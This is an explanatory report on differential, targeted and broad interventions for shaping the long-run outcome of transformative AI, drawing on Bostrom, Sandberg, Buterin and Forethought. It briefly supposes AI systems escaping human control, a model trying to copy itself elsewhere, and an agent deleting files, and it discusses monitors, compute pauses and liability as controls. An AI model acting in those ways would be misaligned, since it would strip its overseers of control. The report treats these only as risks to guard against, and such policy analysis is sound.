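# Differential, targeted and broad interventions for the long-run outcome of transformative AI

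## What differential, targeted and broad interventions are

Differential, targeted and broad interventions are three ways to try to improve the long-run outcome of transformative AI, which is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. A differential intervention changes the relative timing of technologies so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. A targeted intervention works through one or a few causal paths, as when a funder pays for research on how to detect deception by AI models. A broad intervention works through many paths, most of which nobody has specified in advance. The usual examples are education, economic growth, better institutions and better values. Supporters hope that these will make society stronger and so better able to handle AI and other problems. Most of these terms come from philosophers and from writers in effective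 altruism, a movement that tries to find the uses of money and labour that do the most good. These writers have not always used the terms in the same way.

### Transformative AI and existential risk

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the term "transformative AI" for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that has since changed its name. His rough definition compares AI with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. A more detailed one counts AI as transformative if it meets any of three conditions:

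- It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives a change on that scale.
- It could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or earned more than half of its wages, at roughly what people cost.
- It is itself the main driver of such a change, for example as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

None of these conditions requires a machine that can do everything a person can, so the term is looser than "artificial general intelligence" (a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can) or "superintelligence" (one that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every domain).

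Readers often underrate how large a change comparable to the industrial revolution would be. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The shift after the industrial revolution was far larger than those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars, and far larger than what people usually have in mind when they talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". But *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what would make an advance in AI "comparable" to the industrial revolution. Two forecasters who give different dates for transformative AI may therefore be predicting different events.

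An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) introduced the concept. On Bostrom's definition, a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would be horrible but not an existential disaster, because humanity could eventually recover. An empire like that with no prospect of ending would be an existential disaster even if nobody died.

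The transition to advanced AI could go badly in three main ways. People could lose control of AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended. Bostrom imagined a machine that, told to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. People could also deliberately misuse AI, for instance to design a pathogen. And a small group could use AI to gain so much power that nobody else could remove them. Rapid progress would make all three harder to manage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. The "explosion" is a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* traces this idea to the mathematician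 I. J. Good in 1965.

### Three kinds of benefit

In his philosophy dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) uses the idea of the world's development trajectory to explain what difference a good deed today makes to the far future. He suggests picturing the trajectory as a set of graphs over time, one for wealth, another for happiness, and others for technology, science and culture.

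The proximate benefit of curing a child's blindness is that the child can see and has a better life. The cure probably also speeds up development very slightly, since the child grows up to be more productive and the parents have time for other things. The world then follows the same path slightly sooner, whereas a trajectory change alters the path itself. Beckstead thinks Thomas Edison's light bulb mostly sped up development, because somebody else would have invented it later. The United States Constitution is a candidate for a trajectory change, because its framers could easily have written a different document and the one they wrote has been hard to alter since. Preventing an existential catastrophe would be the extreme case of a trajectory change.

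Suppose civilisation lasts a million years, its value soon levels off at one unit per year, and every year counts equally. Bringing everything forward by one year adds at most one unit, because civilisation gains a year at the later, better level and loses one from the poorer beginning. A lasting improvement of one per cent adds about 10,000 units. If civilisation ends when it reaches some dangerous stage of development, rather than on a fixed date, bringing everything forward adds nothing. So a measure that only brings transformative AI forward could greatly benefit people alive today but add little value over the long run, unless the earlier date also changes how the transition goes.

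### Broad and targeted

Beckstead drew a second distinction, between broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future. Broad approaches, in his words, "focus on unforeseeable benefits from ripple effects", while targeted ones aim at more specific effects. He placed attempts on a spectrum, from very broad ones, such as improving education for talented youth, to very targeted ones, such as preventing an asteroid from hitting the Earth. Teaching children to be good stewards of the future falls somewhere between.

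That definition depends on what the person acting can foresee. Someone who pays for a gifted teenager's schooling cannot list the good or the harm that may come of it. Philosophers call this unawareness, meaning that a person has not conceived of some possible consequences and so cannot give them a probability. Beckstead thought nobody knew where on the spectrum the best opportunities lay, and called this a major gap in knowledge.

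Two years later, Wiblin (2015) complained in *What is a 'broad intervention' and what is a 'narrow intervention'?* that people were using "broad" and "narrow" (another word for targeted) to mean several different things. He listed six contrasts. The AI measures used to illustrate them here are not from his post.

1. The chain of causes between the measure and its outcome may be long or short. A funder who pays for mathematics scholarships, hoping that some of the graduates will one day make AI safer, relies on a long one.
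2. There may be many possible paths to the outcome or few. Better forecasting inside governments could help them regulate AI, negotiate over it and respond to accidents, which gives it many.
3. The measure may work in a wide variety of futures or in only one. An inspection scheme for AI chips works only if the leading countries want an agreement and if the most capable systems still need large, visible stocks of chips.
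4. The chain may contain many weak steps, meaning necessary steps that could easily fail, or few. A law requiring outside audits of AI developers has several. The legislature has to pass it, the regulator has to hire competent staff, and the auditors have to find the fault that matters.
5. A weak step may come early or late. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models may well find a method that reveals a dangerous goal, and the doubtful step comes afterwards, when a developer under commercial pressure has to act on the finding.
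6. The paths may begin few and multiply, or begin many and converge. A campaign for a national AI safety institute must first win a budget vote. Once the institute exists it can test models, advise ministers and train specialists.

A measure can easily be broad on one of these contrasts and narrow on another. Wiblin thought that most real plans mix the two, and gave the example of lobbying on education policy, which has to change the law before it can have its many effects. The fifth contrast also matters for a practical reason that has little to do with breadth, which is that a funder can find out that a plan has failed before spending most of the money if the weak step comes early rather than late.

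Counting the steps is difficult. Wiblin's rule of thumb was to ignore any step that is at least 99 per cent likely to happen, though he admitted that this doesn't settle how much to count as a single step. The choice can matter, because twenty independent steps that are each 99 per cent likely have an 82 per cent chance of all succeeding.

Wiblin made two further points that apply to any diagram of this kind. First, a narrow plan may be worth pursuing despite its fragility if its effect is large enough when it works. Plans should therefore be judged by their leverage, the expected change in the long-run outcome per additional unit of money or labour. Leverage tends to be higher where a problem is neglected, meaning that it receives few resources relative to its size. Second, it matters whether a plan makes the outcome better or worse on balance. If better forecasting turned out to be harmful,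 having a dozen routes to it would make the harm more likely. He thought that people who favoured broad or robust plans usually ignored this.

### The number of steps and the number of paths

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Comment on 'What is a 'broad intervention''*, cut the list down to two dimensions. He uses "direct" and "indirect" for the number of steps in a chain, and "narrow" (or "targeted") and "broad" for the number of paths. All four combinations occur in work on AI:

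- Direct and narrow: a company installs a monitor that stops one of its AI agents from deleting files.
- Direct and broad: a company secures the files that contain its model, which guards against foreign spies, criminals, disloyal staff and a model that tries to copy itself elsewhere.
- Indirect and narrow: a foundation pays for a doctorate in the hope that the thesis will change how one kind of model learns.
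- Indirect and broad: a government improves the teaching of science in its schools.

Cotton-Barratt was especially suspicious of measures that are both indirect and narrow, because a mistake about any one step can undo the whole effect. Suppose each step in a chain has an 80 per cent chance of success. A chain of six steps then succeeds about 26 per cent of the time, and a chain of two steps 64 per cent. With five independent six-step chains, the chance that at least one succeeds is 78 per cent. Independence is a generous assumption, however, because chains that all run through the same ministry or company may fail together, which would make the apparent breadth worth much less.

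He also proposed holding direct, narrow measures to a higher standard of proof, because evidence about them is easier to get. A company can test its file-deletion monitor this month, but nobody can test the long-run effects of science teaching that way. Science teaching also has a long lag, which is the time between paying for a measure and its effect on the outcome.

Whether a measure is broad or narrow depends on the outcome being considered. Wiblin lists the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets, among typical broad interventions. *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, a reference page on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, gives bed nets as its example of a narrow one. Both classifications are right because they concern different outcomes. A net saves a life in one way and in very few steps. If the aim is "general human empowerment", as it is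 on Wiblin's list, the same net works through everything the survivor goes on to do. Calling a measure broad or narrow therefore requires specifying the outcome, which here is how well the future goes after transformative AI.

### Differential development

Whether an intervention is differential is a separate question, about timing. Bostrom introduced "differential technological development" in 2002 and defined it as "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies". He gave special weight to technologies that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons. He preferred this to relying on bans because he did not expect bans to stop all development.

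A differential intervention can work either by speeding up a protective technology or by delaying a dangerous one. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in ten years and the defence against it in twelve, leaving the world exposed for two years. Bringing the defence forward by three years closes the gap, and so does delaying the danger by three. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) makes a similar case for delay, arguing that scaling up a technology slowly allows more time for safeguards, including AI safety research. Uniform acceleration, which speeds up dangerous and protective technologies alike, shortens the exposed period but doesn't eliminate it. If everything happens twice as fast, the danger arrives in year five and the defence in year six.

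Some protections are not technologies. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), argued that a good outcome from very rapid AI progress also depends on solving problems in decision theory (how an agent ought to choose) and value theory (what is worth wanting) before anyone builds the first AI capable of such progress. They therefore proposed "differential intellectual progress", or prioritizing insights that reduce risk over insights that increase it. For AI, this means that work on safety should outpace work on capability. A post for the research group Convergence Analysis uses a broader term, "differential progress", which includes changes that are not mainly intellectual, such as the spread of democracy to countries where everyone has already heard of it. The EA Forum's *Differential progress* notes that Bostrom later extended "technology" to cover institutional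 designs and ideologies, which makes his term roughly equivalent to "differential progress". In this report, "differential development" has that broad sense.

Whether something counts as protective depends on which danger is being considered. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting, because he thought it could shorten the period in which people had dangerous nanotechnology and no defence against it. He knew superintelligence had dangers of its own, but he expected humanity to have to face them eventually.

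### Why "differential" and "targeted" are separate ideas

"Differential" refers to the order in which things arrive, and "targeted" refers to the number of paths by which a measure works, so a measure can be either one without being the other. People easily confuse the two because the standard example of each is a grant for AI safety research.

| | Targeted (few paths) | Broad (many paths) |
|---|---|---|
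| **Differential** (puts protection ahead of danger) | Funding one safety method | Raising society's wisdom faster than its power |
| **Uniform or undirected** (does not aim to change the order) | Speeding up one dual-use technology | Economic growth |

A funder who backs one method for detecting deception by AI models is trying to make a particular protection arrive sooner by a particular route. If the method also helps developers build more capable models, the danger arrives sooner too. Capability spillover is the extent to which work meant to make AI safer also makes it more powerful. Enough spillover would move the grant into the bottom row.

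People tend to forget the top right cell, which covers interventions that are both differential and broad. In *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive Sum Project*, Brian Tomasik treats technology as double-edged and tentatively favours advancing the social sciences and a cosmopolitan outlook relative to technology as a whole. This is differential, but it doesn't single out a particular technology or route. Teaching notes from the Future of Humanity Institute's *W8 Differential progress* also list better coordination and greater wisdom as robustly good directions.

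Faster AI chips are a targeted measure with no differential aim. They are dual-use, meaning they serve both protective and dangerous purposes. The same chip can train a model or help researchers test it for faults. Bostrom regarded developments that advance offence and defence equally as neutral for security, unless a country one trusts gets them first.

Economic growth is the hardest to classify. Convergence Analysis lists it as a possible example of both risk-reducing and risk-increasing development, because its effects are so disputed. Counting it as uniform is a reasonable first approximation, but there is a serious argument that growth indirectly changes the order in which technologies arrive. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes economic models, by Jones and by Aschenbrenner, in which inventors choose between ordinary technology and safety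 technology, and societies put more weight on safety as they get richer. If those models are right, growth that at first speeds up everything could eventually favour protective technology, provided that the world survives long enough to become that rich.

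## The case for changing the order in which technologies arrive

Growth may eventually favour protective technology, but a government or foundation worried about a particular danger may not want to wait. It can try to change the order of arrival directly, by funding protective technologies or obstructing dangerous ones. Most people who recommend this rely on an argument that Bostrom developed between 2002 and 2014, though some of its steps are much stronger than others.

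### Bostrom's argument

The argument starts from Bostrom's view that probably nobody can stop the development of a technology that is feasible and could make a lot of money. There are too many independent states, they can't watch everyone, and some technologies need neither rare materials nor large factories. A ban that some people break may still be good enough if each violation does limited damage, as when a few firms go on making ozone-destroying chemicals. But a single laboratory that released self-replicating machines into the natural environment could destroy everything, even if every other laboratory obeyed the ban.

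In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes the technological completion conjecture, which is that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, as long as scientific and technological work doesn't effectively stop. A capability here is something like being able to fly or edit genes, which people might achieve through several inventions. If nobody funds the obvious route to a capability, somebody will reach it by another route, or general progress will make the obvious route so easy that a tiny effort succeeds.

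Bostrom didn't claim to have proved this. A capability might be physically possible but too hard to ever reach, or it might depend on a technology that nobody happens to develop. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, adds that a civilisation has finite time and matter, so it must leave even some fairly simple machines unbuilt. He finds this objection uninteresting, because what matters is whether somebody could obtain a significant capability if they wanted it. As evidence for the conjecture, he cites a few old ideas that came true. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by rotating screw centuries before the helicopter, and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote in 1923 about using genetic engineering to improve human health.

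Examples like these can't establish much, since nobody keeps a matching list of the ideas that came to nothing. One of them even suggests that a technology can be delayed for a very long time before it is eventually built. Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and by 1991 engineers had built most of it. Sandberg notes that craftsmen of Babbage's time could probably have made the parts precisely enough, so a feasible machine with obvious uses went unbuilt for more than a century and a half without a ban. Someone who worries about AI would consider a delay that long close to complete success.

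The last step is about timing. In *Superintelligence* (2014), which the EA Forum summary *Differential technological development* quotes at length, Bostrom imagines a policymaker who wants to cut funding for a risky field. Scientists object that the cut is futile because someone else will do the work anyway. Bostrom replies that it still matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context, and that funding can affect all of these. He also observes that scientists almost never raise the futility objection to a proposed increase in their funding, even though the extra money would also be wasted if the same discoveries were coming regardless.

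Bostrom suspects self-interest, but also offers a second explanation. Suppose a technology brings a small benefit to the country that invents it and a larger harm to everybody. A country that expects others to develop it anyway may decide it might as well have the benefit, even if it cares about the rest of the world. If every country reasons this way, the harm becomes certain.

This last step holds even if the completion conjecture is false, as long as the danger will probably arrive at some point and somebody can shift the dates enough to make a difference.

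Sandberg imagines two histories in which a different order would have helped. If people had invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages, the peoples of the Americas might have escaped the epidemics that ships brought from Europe. If space rockets had come before nuclear weapons, some people might have been living off the planet by the time a nuclear war became possible. But a protection also has to reach the people in danger, which may happen long after it is invented. Sandberg mentions that inoculation against smallpox appears in Chinese records from 1549 and may be several centuries older. It did not help the people who were then dying of smallpox in the Americas.

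### Four kinds of technology

Bostrom's definition separates dangerous technologies from beneficial ones. This is rather coarse, because a protection can work in more than one way. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, a group that included Sandberg, proposed four categories instead:

- Risk-increasing technologies harm society gradually or make a catastrophe possible. An AI model that can break into computer systems without human help is one.
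- Safety technologies modify a risky technology so that it does less harm. A training method that stops a model from pursuing goals nobody intended would be a safety technology.
- Defensive technologies reduce the risk but leave the risky technology as it is. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests AI systems that screen for attempts to synthesise pandemic viruses. They would protect people even if a criminal had a capable model to help with the design.
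- Substitute technologies provide similar benefits at less risk. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants companies to build AI as a tool that responds to its user rather than as a highly autonomous agent, as Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, explains.

Substitutes are especially interesting because they weaken demand for the dangerous technology. Sandberg's example is whale oil, which became unnecessary once petroleum products met people's demand for light. A ban on whale oil would have had to overcome that demand. It is doubtful that AI tools could do the same as petroleum, because a company that wants to save on staff costs may not accept a tool that needs someone to operate it.

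The date that matters for a safety technology is when people actually use it, because it can exist for years before it makes anything safer. Sandberg describes permissive action links, the coded locks that the United States began to put on its nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Officers resented them, the armed forces took many years to install them properly, and somebody may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

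In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink and colleagues offer the categories only as a way to generate policy options, which they say governments should then examine more broadly. They renamed the approach for the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).

### A timing model

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how much the order could matter. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives in year 10, a complete defence against it arrives in year 16, and each of the six years between carries a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. The chance of getting through all six years is 0.98⁶, or about 88.6 per cent, so the total risk is about 11.4 per cent.

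| Change | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Years exposed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 16 | 6 | 11.4% |
| Defence two years earlier | 10 | 14 | 4 | 7.8% |
| Danger two years later | 12 | 16 | 4 | 7.8% |
| Both two years earlier | 8 | 14 | 6 | 11.4% |
| Both dates cut by 20% | 8 | 12.8 | 4.8 | 9.2% |

Again, speeding up the defence helps as much as delaying the danger. Bringing both forward by two years achieves nothing, because the exposed period starts sooner but lasts just as long.

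The 20 per cent cut shortens the exposed period from 6 years to 4.8. This uniform acceleration lowers the risk only because the model adds risk for each calendar year. That assumption is reasonable for a catastrophe whose timing doesn't depend on the pace of research, such as a war between great powers, but not for one caused by the research itself. Suppose each new generation of AI models has some chance of escaping human control. Developers who get through the same generations in 4.8 years take the same risks in less time, so the yearly risk rises to about 2.5 per cent and the total is again 11.4 per cent.

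Acceleration can also do harm if the defence doesn't speed up too. Suppose the defence is a treaty, and diplomats need until year 16 to agree on it however quickly the engineers work. If faster research brings the danger forward to year 8, the world is exposed for eight years and the risk is 14.9 per cent.

The result also depends on the assumption that the defence is complete. If it only halves the yearly risk, the total risk up to year 40 is about 30 per cent, and having the defence two years earlier reduces that total by 1.4 percentage points instead of 3.7. A funder of such a defence should probably spend the money on improving it rather than on getting it sooner.

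### When bans have held

Sandberg collected attempts to ban or restrict technologies, which give some evidence of how far people can move these dates. Many of the failed attempts began with an industry that wanted to keep out a competitor. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for it. The United States tried in the 1990s to limit the spread of strong encryption through export controls, but code is easy to copy and the internet was growing. Drug production and use remain widespread after decades of prohibition, although prohibition did drastically reduce scientific research on the drugs.

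Other restrictions have worked better. A United Nations protocol banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle, and interest in them seems to have stayed low, although some countries have developed lasers that dazzle people or blind equipment. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep, but few people wanted it in the first place. The basic secrets of nuclear weapons became known, but governments could still control the materials and key components, and political pressure did more than law to limit the number of nuclear states. In 2006 the United States curbed online gambling by forbidding banks and card companies to process the payments, without outlawing the gambling itself.

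None of the bans Sandberg examined was completely effective, but he concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one authority can make and enforce the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the rewards are high, and when many regulators and developers are involved.

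Nielsen (2024) thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, he compares bans to the locks on his house, which won't stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He also doubts that "large commercial potential" is a fixed property of a technology. Public opposition seems to have stopped or greatly delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop, without any law against them. If that expense means they lacked large commercial potential, then commercial potential depends partly on what the public will accept, which campaigners can change.

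Nielsen is right about this, and the timing model strengthens his case. A ban that leaks after two years reduces the risk as much as a defence that arrives two years early. Bostrom's worry about a single breach shows that a leaky ban can't be the whole solution to a self-replicating danger, but the delay can still be useful. Bostrom himself relied on delay in the same 2002 paper. He imagined a laboratory building a nanotechnological assembler, a machine able to make a huge range of structures, before anyone had a defence against what it could make. He thought other countries should then restrict such machines until they had the defence, first through regulation and monitoring, then by force if necessary.

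AI is a mixed case by Sandberg's criteria. Its most advanced systems depend on big data centres and on chips that few companies can make. Nielsen points to ASML, a Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing chips. The United States pressed ASML in 2018 to restrict sales to China, and Nielsen thinks a rival might need well over a decade to catch up. A similar bottleneck made nuclear materials controllable. But AI has many developers, and the rewards for building it are enormous.

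The bottleneck may also matter less over time. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin defended the bill against the charge that it threatened open-source software, but later decided that it was too closely tied to the technology of the time, citing DeepSeek v3, a leading Chinese model that cost only $6 million to train. Restrictions on large-scale training might therefore work for some years and then gradually become ineffective.

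A ban would also affect some developers more than others. Sandberg finds that bans affect open research and commerce much more than secret work, because scientists and companies need grants, customers and a good reputation. Buterin expects governments to exempt their militaries, and the companies that work closely with them, from AI safety rules, and he thinks militaries are the most likely source of a disaster. A badly designed AI ban could resemble drug prohibition, and research that might have made the technology safer could be among the first work to stop.

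### Speeding up protections

The best-known attempts to speed up a technology are the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Sandberg thinks each probably brought its technology forward by a decade or more. He also thinks they are bad examples, because both were part of a national security race and used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Hardly any protective technology will get money on that scale.

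He prefers solar power, which its backers intended as a substitute for fossil fuels. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 per cent each time total shipments have doubled. Ten doublings at that rate cut the price by 89 per cent. Early buyers paid more than other sources of energy cost, but their purchases gave manufacturers practice. Modules became cheaper, more people bought them, and the extra sales lowered the price again.

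This is good evidence that sustained support can help a protective technology take off, but weaker evidence about how much sooner it does so. Falling prices raise sales just as rising sales lower prices, so the curve alone can't show how many years of progress a given period of subsidy produced. Sandberg lists other causes of falling prices, such as standard designs and improvements that spill over from similar products. He also warns that such curves sometimes reflect survivorship bias, since people draw them for products that succeeded.

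Something like the solar curve might apply to mass-produced AI-related protections, such as air filters against engineered diseases. AI safety research is different because it isn't mass-produced. Sandberg thinks research often yields most when a field is new and researchers can learn a lot from small efforts. If so, funding a neglected kind of safety research early could bring results forward more than spending the same money later.

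He also takes from Sarewitz and Nelson three conditions for solving a human problem with technology. The technology should act directly on the cause of the problem, people should be able to judge whether it has worked without much argument about values, and the research should improve a standardised technical core that already exists. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers meets all three. Experts expect quantum computers to break nearly all present encryption, they can test a replacement against known attacks, and they are building on a mature field. Research on AI alignment, which tries to give AI systems safe goals, acts on the cause but does worse on the second condition. As Nielsen notes, people disagree about which human values an AI system should respect, so they may also disagree about whether a method has worked.

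### How many people have to agree

Speeding up a protection has the practical advantage that one willing funder may be enough. Sandberg explains this with the unilateralist's curse, which he had described earlier with Bostrom and Thomas Douglas. Suppose ten well-meaning laboratories could each release a new organism, and the release would do more harm than good. Each laboratory has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging this. If they decide independently, the most optimistic laboratory determines the outcome, and the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

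The same arithmetic helps a project that really is beneficial. Suppose ten foundations consider a good vaccine project, and each has a 70 per cent chance of wrongly turning it down. The chance that at least one pays for it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. A pause in dangerous research is harder to achieve, because every developer has to take part. If ten developers each have a 90 per cent chance of keeping to it, the chance that all of them do is only about 35 per cent.

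These figures overstate the case for funding protections. Foundations read the same reports and hire from the same places, so they may all turn down the same good project. A single foundation may also not have enough money to fund the project alone. The calculation assumes that the project is protective, which can be hard to tell in advance. If the project is harmful, letting any foundation fund it without the others' agreement makes it more likely to go ahead, which is the unilateralist's curse.

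Funding also has a political advantage. Sandberg observes that researchers resist any threat to their money, as Bostrom's policymaker found, but welcome new money for something desirable. He expects this advantage to disappear where people see the budget as fixed, because a new grant for one field then looks like a cut for another.

### Defensive acceleration

Buterin's "d/acc", short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", has brought these ideas to many people outside academic philosophy. He set it out in a late 2023 essay, "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) reported as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin wants people to develop technology quickly, but to favour whatever makes defence easier than attack. He means defence against physical attack, disease, cyberattack and false information.

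Buterin's main addition to Bostrom is the "decentralized and democratic" part. He argues that liberal societies do best where defence is easy, and he expects easy attack to lead to either constant danger or a strong ruler who offers protection and never leaves. He therefore objects to defences that depend on a central authority, because the authority may be the problem. He complains that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne.

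Nielsen criticises differential development for treating more technology as the cure for technology, and so shifting power towards the people who build it. Favouring technologies that shift less power partly answers this criticism. For example, a pocket device that detects viruses in the air shifts less power than a state monitoring system does, but people still have to trust whoever designs it.

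In Buterin's picture of success, a new virus appears in 2042. Air filters in most buildings already slow its spread. People download an update that lets their pocket testers detect it. About 60 per cent of them wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, and two months later the outbreak is over. Nobody had to predict this virus or compel anyone to do anything. Air filters would also help against a virus that someone had designed with AI.

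It is less clear how such measures would help against an AI system that escapes control. Secure software would make it harder for the system to take over other computers. But in the 2023 essay, Buterin's proposal for superintelligence was instead to build AI as tools, then connect people to them more and more closely, and finally merge the two. He admitted in 2025 that this proposal had felt unconnected to the rest of the argument.

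People have tried to put the general idea into practice. When 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, interviewed Buterin, it also promoted a programme called def/acc at EF, an investor that helps people found companies. Programmes like this can show that founders are interested, but to show that they made a protection arrive earlier, someone would have to estimate when it would have arrived without them.

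Buterin found the objection from people who work on AI safety more compelling than the others to the 2023 essay. They said the world could build all these defences if very capable AI were half a century away. But AI might match humans in only three years and reach superintelligence three years after that, in which case speeding up good technologies wouldn't be enough and somebody would also have to slow down the bad ones.

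### Using AI to speed up the protections

Forethought proposes addressing the shortage of time by having AI do more of the protective work. *AI Tools for Existential Security* recommends speeding up three groups of applications. The first would help people see problems coming, for example by forecasting or checking facts. The second would help rivals cooperate, for instance by negotiating for them or verifying that they keep to treaties. The third would address specific dangers, and its most important application may be automating AI safety research. If developers automate that research early enough, relative to research that makes AI more powerful, safety methods might keep up.

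Companies will build many of these tools anyway once AI is good enough. Forethought concedes that it is hard to imagine bringing an important one forward by decades. The gain may be a few weeks or months for obviously profitable applications, and many months or even years for those that investors overlook or have no reason to want.

A foundation could pursue that gain in several ways. It could pay people to collect examples of good safety research for developers to train models on. It could pay for a benchmark, a standard test that developers can use to measure and improve how well their systems negotiate. It could also deal with obstacles unrelated to AI, such as a ministry having no procedure for using a forecasting tool. As AI takes over more research, the largest gains might come from persuading companies and governments to spend more computing power on safety.

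Forethought argues that a few weeks could matter because AI could be improving so fast that a short delay makes a large difference in what systems can do, and a small speed-up could bring in a protection just before the danger instead of just after it. In the timing model, closing a three-month gap lowers the risk by only about 0.5 percentage points if the risk in that period is 2 per cent a year, but by about 5.4 points if it is 20 per cent a year. The proposal is therefore most attractive to people who expect a short and very dangerous transition, and much less so to people who expect the risk to be spread over decades.

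Forethought wanted about 30 per cent of people working on existential risk to make this their focus in 2025, and thought the share could later rise above half. Both figures are judgements rather than calculated estimates. Some of the tools also have dangers. A small group could use better coordination to seize power and keep it. A tool that lets people make unbreakable promises would also let them commit to carrying out threats.

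### Slowing the danger

Buterin responded to the same objection by asking which rules he would support if superintelligence were perhaps five years away. His first choice was legal liability, which lets people sue whoever is responsible for harm an AI system causes. He would hold users liable first. Users who may have to pay for that harm will prefer systems that follow instructions, so developers who want customers will build them. Some users have too little money to pay for a catastrophe, so he would also consider holding AI service providers and developers liable.

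Liability of this kind slows autonomous agents more than tools because it raises their cost more, much as public opposition raised the cost of some nuclear technology. Buterin would also like to hold people liable if an AI system takes over their equipment and uses it to do great harm. Hospitals, banks and laboratories would then have a reason to secure their computers, so this defence would arrive sooner.

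If Buterin became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. Makers of industrial AI hardware would add a chip that lets the hardware run only if three international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military, sign an approval every week. Consumer computers would not need the chip. He thinks the scheme would do developers little harm unless the bodies withheld a signature.

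How much such a pause helps depends on how much work is done on the defence in the meantime. Suppose governments in the timing model delay the danger by two years, from year 10 to year 12. If work on the defence goes on as before, the risk falls from 11.4 to 7.8 per cent. If that work stops too, the defence is delayed to year 18, so the gap is still six years and the pause achieves nothing. If people are alarmed enough to do four years' work on the defence in two, the gap shrinks to two years and the risk to about 4 per cent. Buterin is counting on something like this last case, since he claims that a year in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacency.

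Buterin's proposal fits badly with Forethought's. If AI systems are to do most of the safety research, they will need a great deal of computing power, and his pause would take most of it away. He designed the signatures so that the three bodies couldn't practically approve one machine without approving all the others. This makes cheating harder, but it also prevents them from making an exception for a data centre running safety research. They would have to hope that people could do the research with the computing power that remained.

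A narrower pause would avoid this. A developer could suspend the training that makes its models more capable and let safety researchers keep using its existing models. It could do so without waiting for a treaty, but if its rivals carried on, the pause would delay the danger by no more than the developer's lead, which might be a few months. A longer delay would require the rivals to stop too, and they would want a way to check that everyone had.

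## The case for targeted work on the transition to advanced AI

Safety research, liability rules and pauses all target the period when people develop advanced AI. A donor could reasonably ask why that period deserves special attention, since schools, hospitals and honest courts also shape the future. People who favour targeted work give three separate reasons: people today can influence the distant future almost only through AI, preventing a catastrophe has lasting effects, and few others fund the work.

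### The bottleneck argument

The bottleneck argument starts from the claim that somebody will eventually build superintelligence unless civilisation collapses first. Once superintelligence exists, it or whoever controls it will decide most of what happens. If so, almost anything people do today can change the far future only by changing how the development of superintelligence goes. Work aimed at that development should usually change it more than work that affects it incidentally.

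In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) hold a strong version of these premises. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. They expect superintelligence soon and think catastrophe is highly likely by default. They describe four routes to it: loss of control, misuse, entrenched power and war between great powers.

Supporters of the bottleneck argument have had to answer the surprising claim that donating bed nets through the Against Malaria Foundation does more to make superintelligence go well, through its many ripple effects, than direct research on AI strategy or the mathematics of safe AI. They replied that this is implausible, but admitted that people poorly understand both ripple effects and how AI safety research itself will affect the world.

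Some illustrative numbers show why the reply is still attractive. Suppose a donor has $1 million and can save a life for every $5,000 spent on bed nets, saving 200 people in total. If everyone on Earth had equal influence over how AI turns out, those 200 people would have about one forty-millionth of the total. Now suppose the AI safety field spends $500 million a year and has a thousandth of the total influence. The donor's $1 million would pay for one five-hundredth of the field's work, and so for one five-hundred-thousandth of the total influence, which is 80 times the share held by the 200 people saved.

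The inputs are invented, but the field's share would have to be below about one in 80,000 for the nets to do better. The survivors will also push in different directions, so much of their influence will cancel out, whereas safety researchers are at least trying to push the same way. If the safety research turned out to make AI more dangerous, though, more influence would do more harm.

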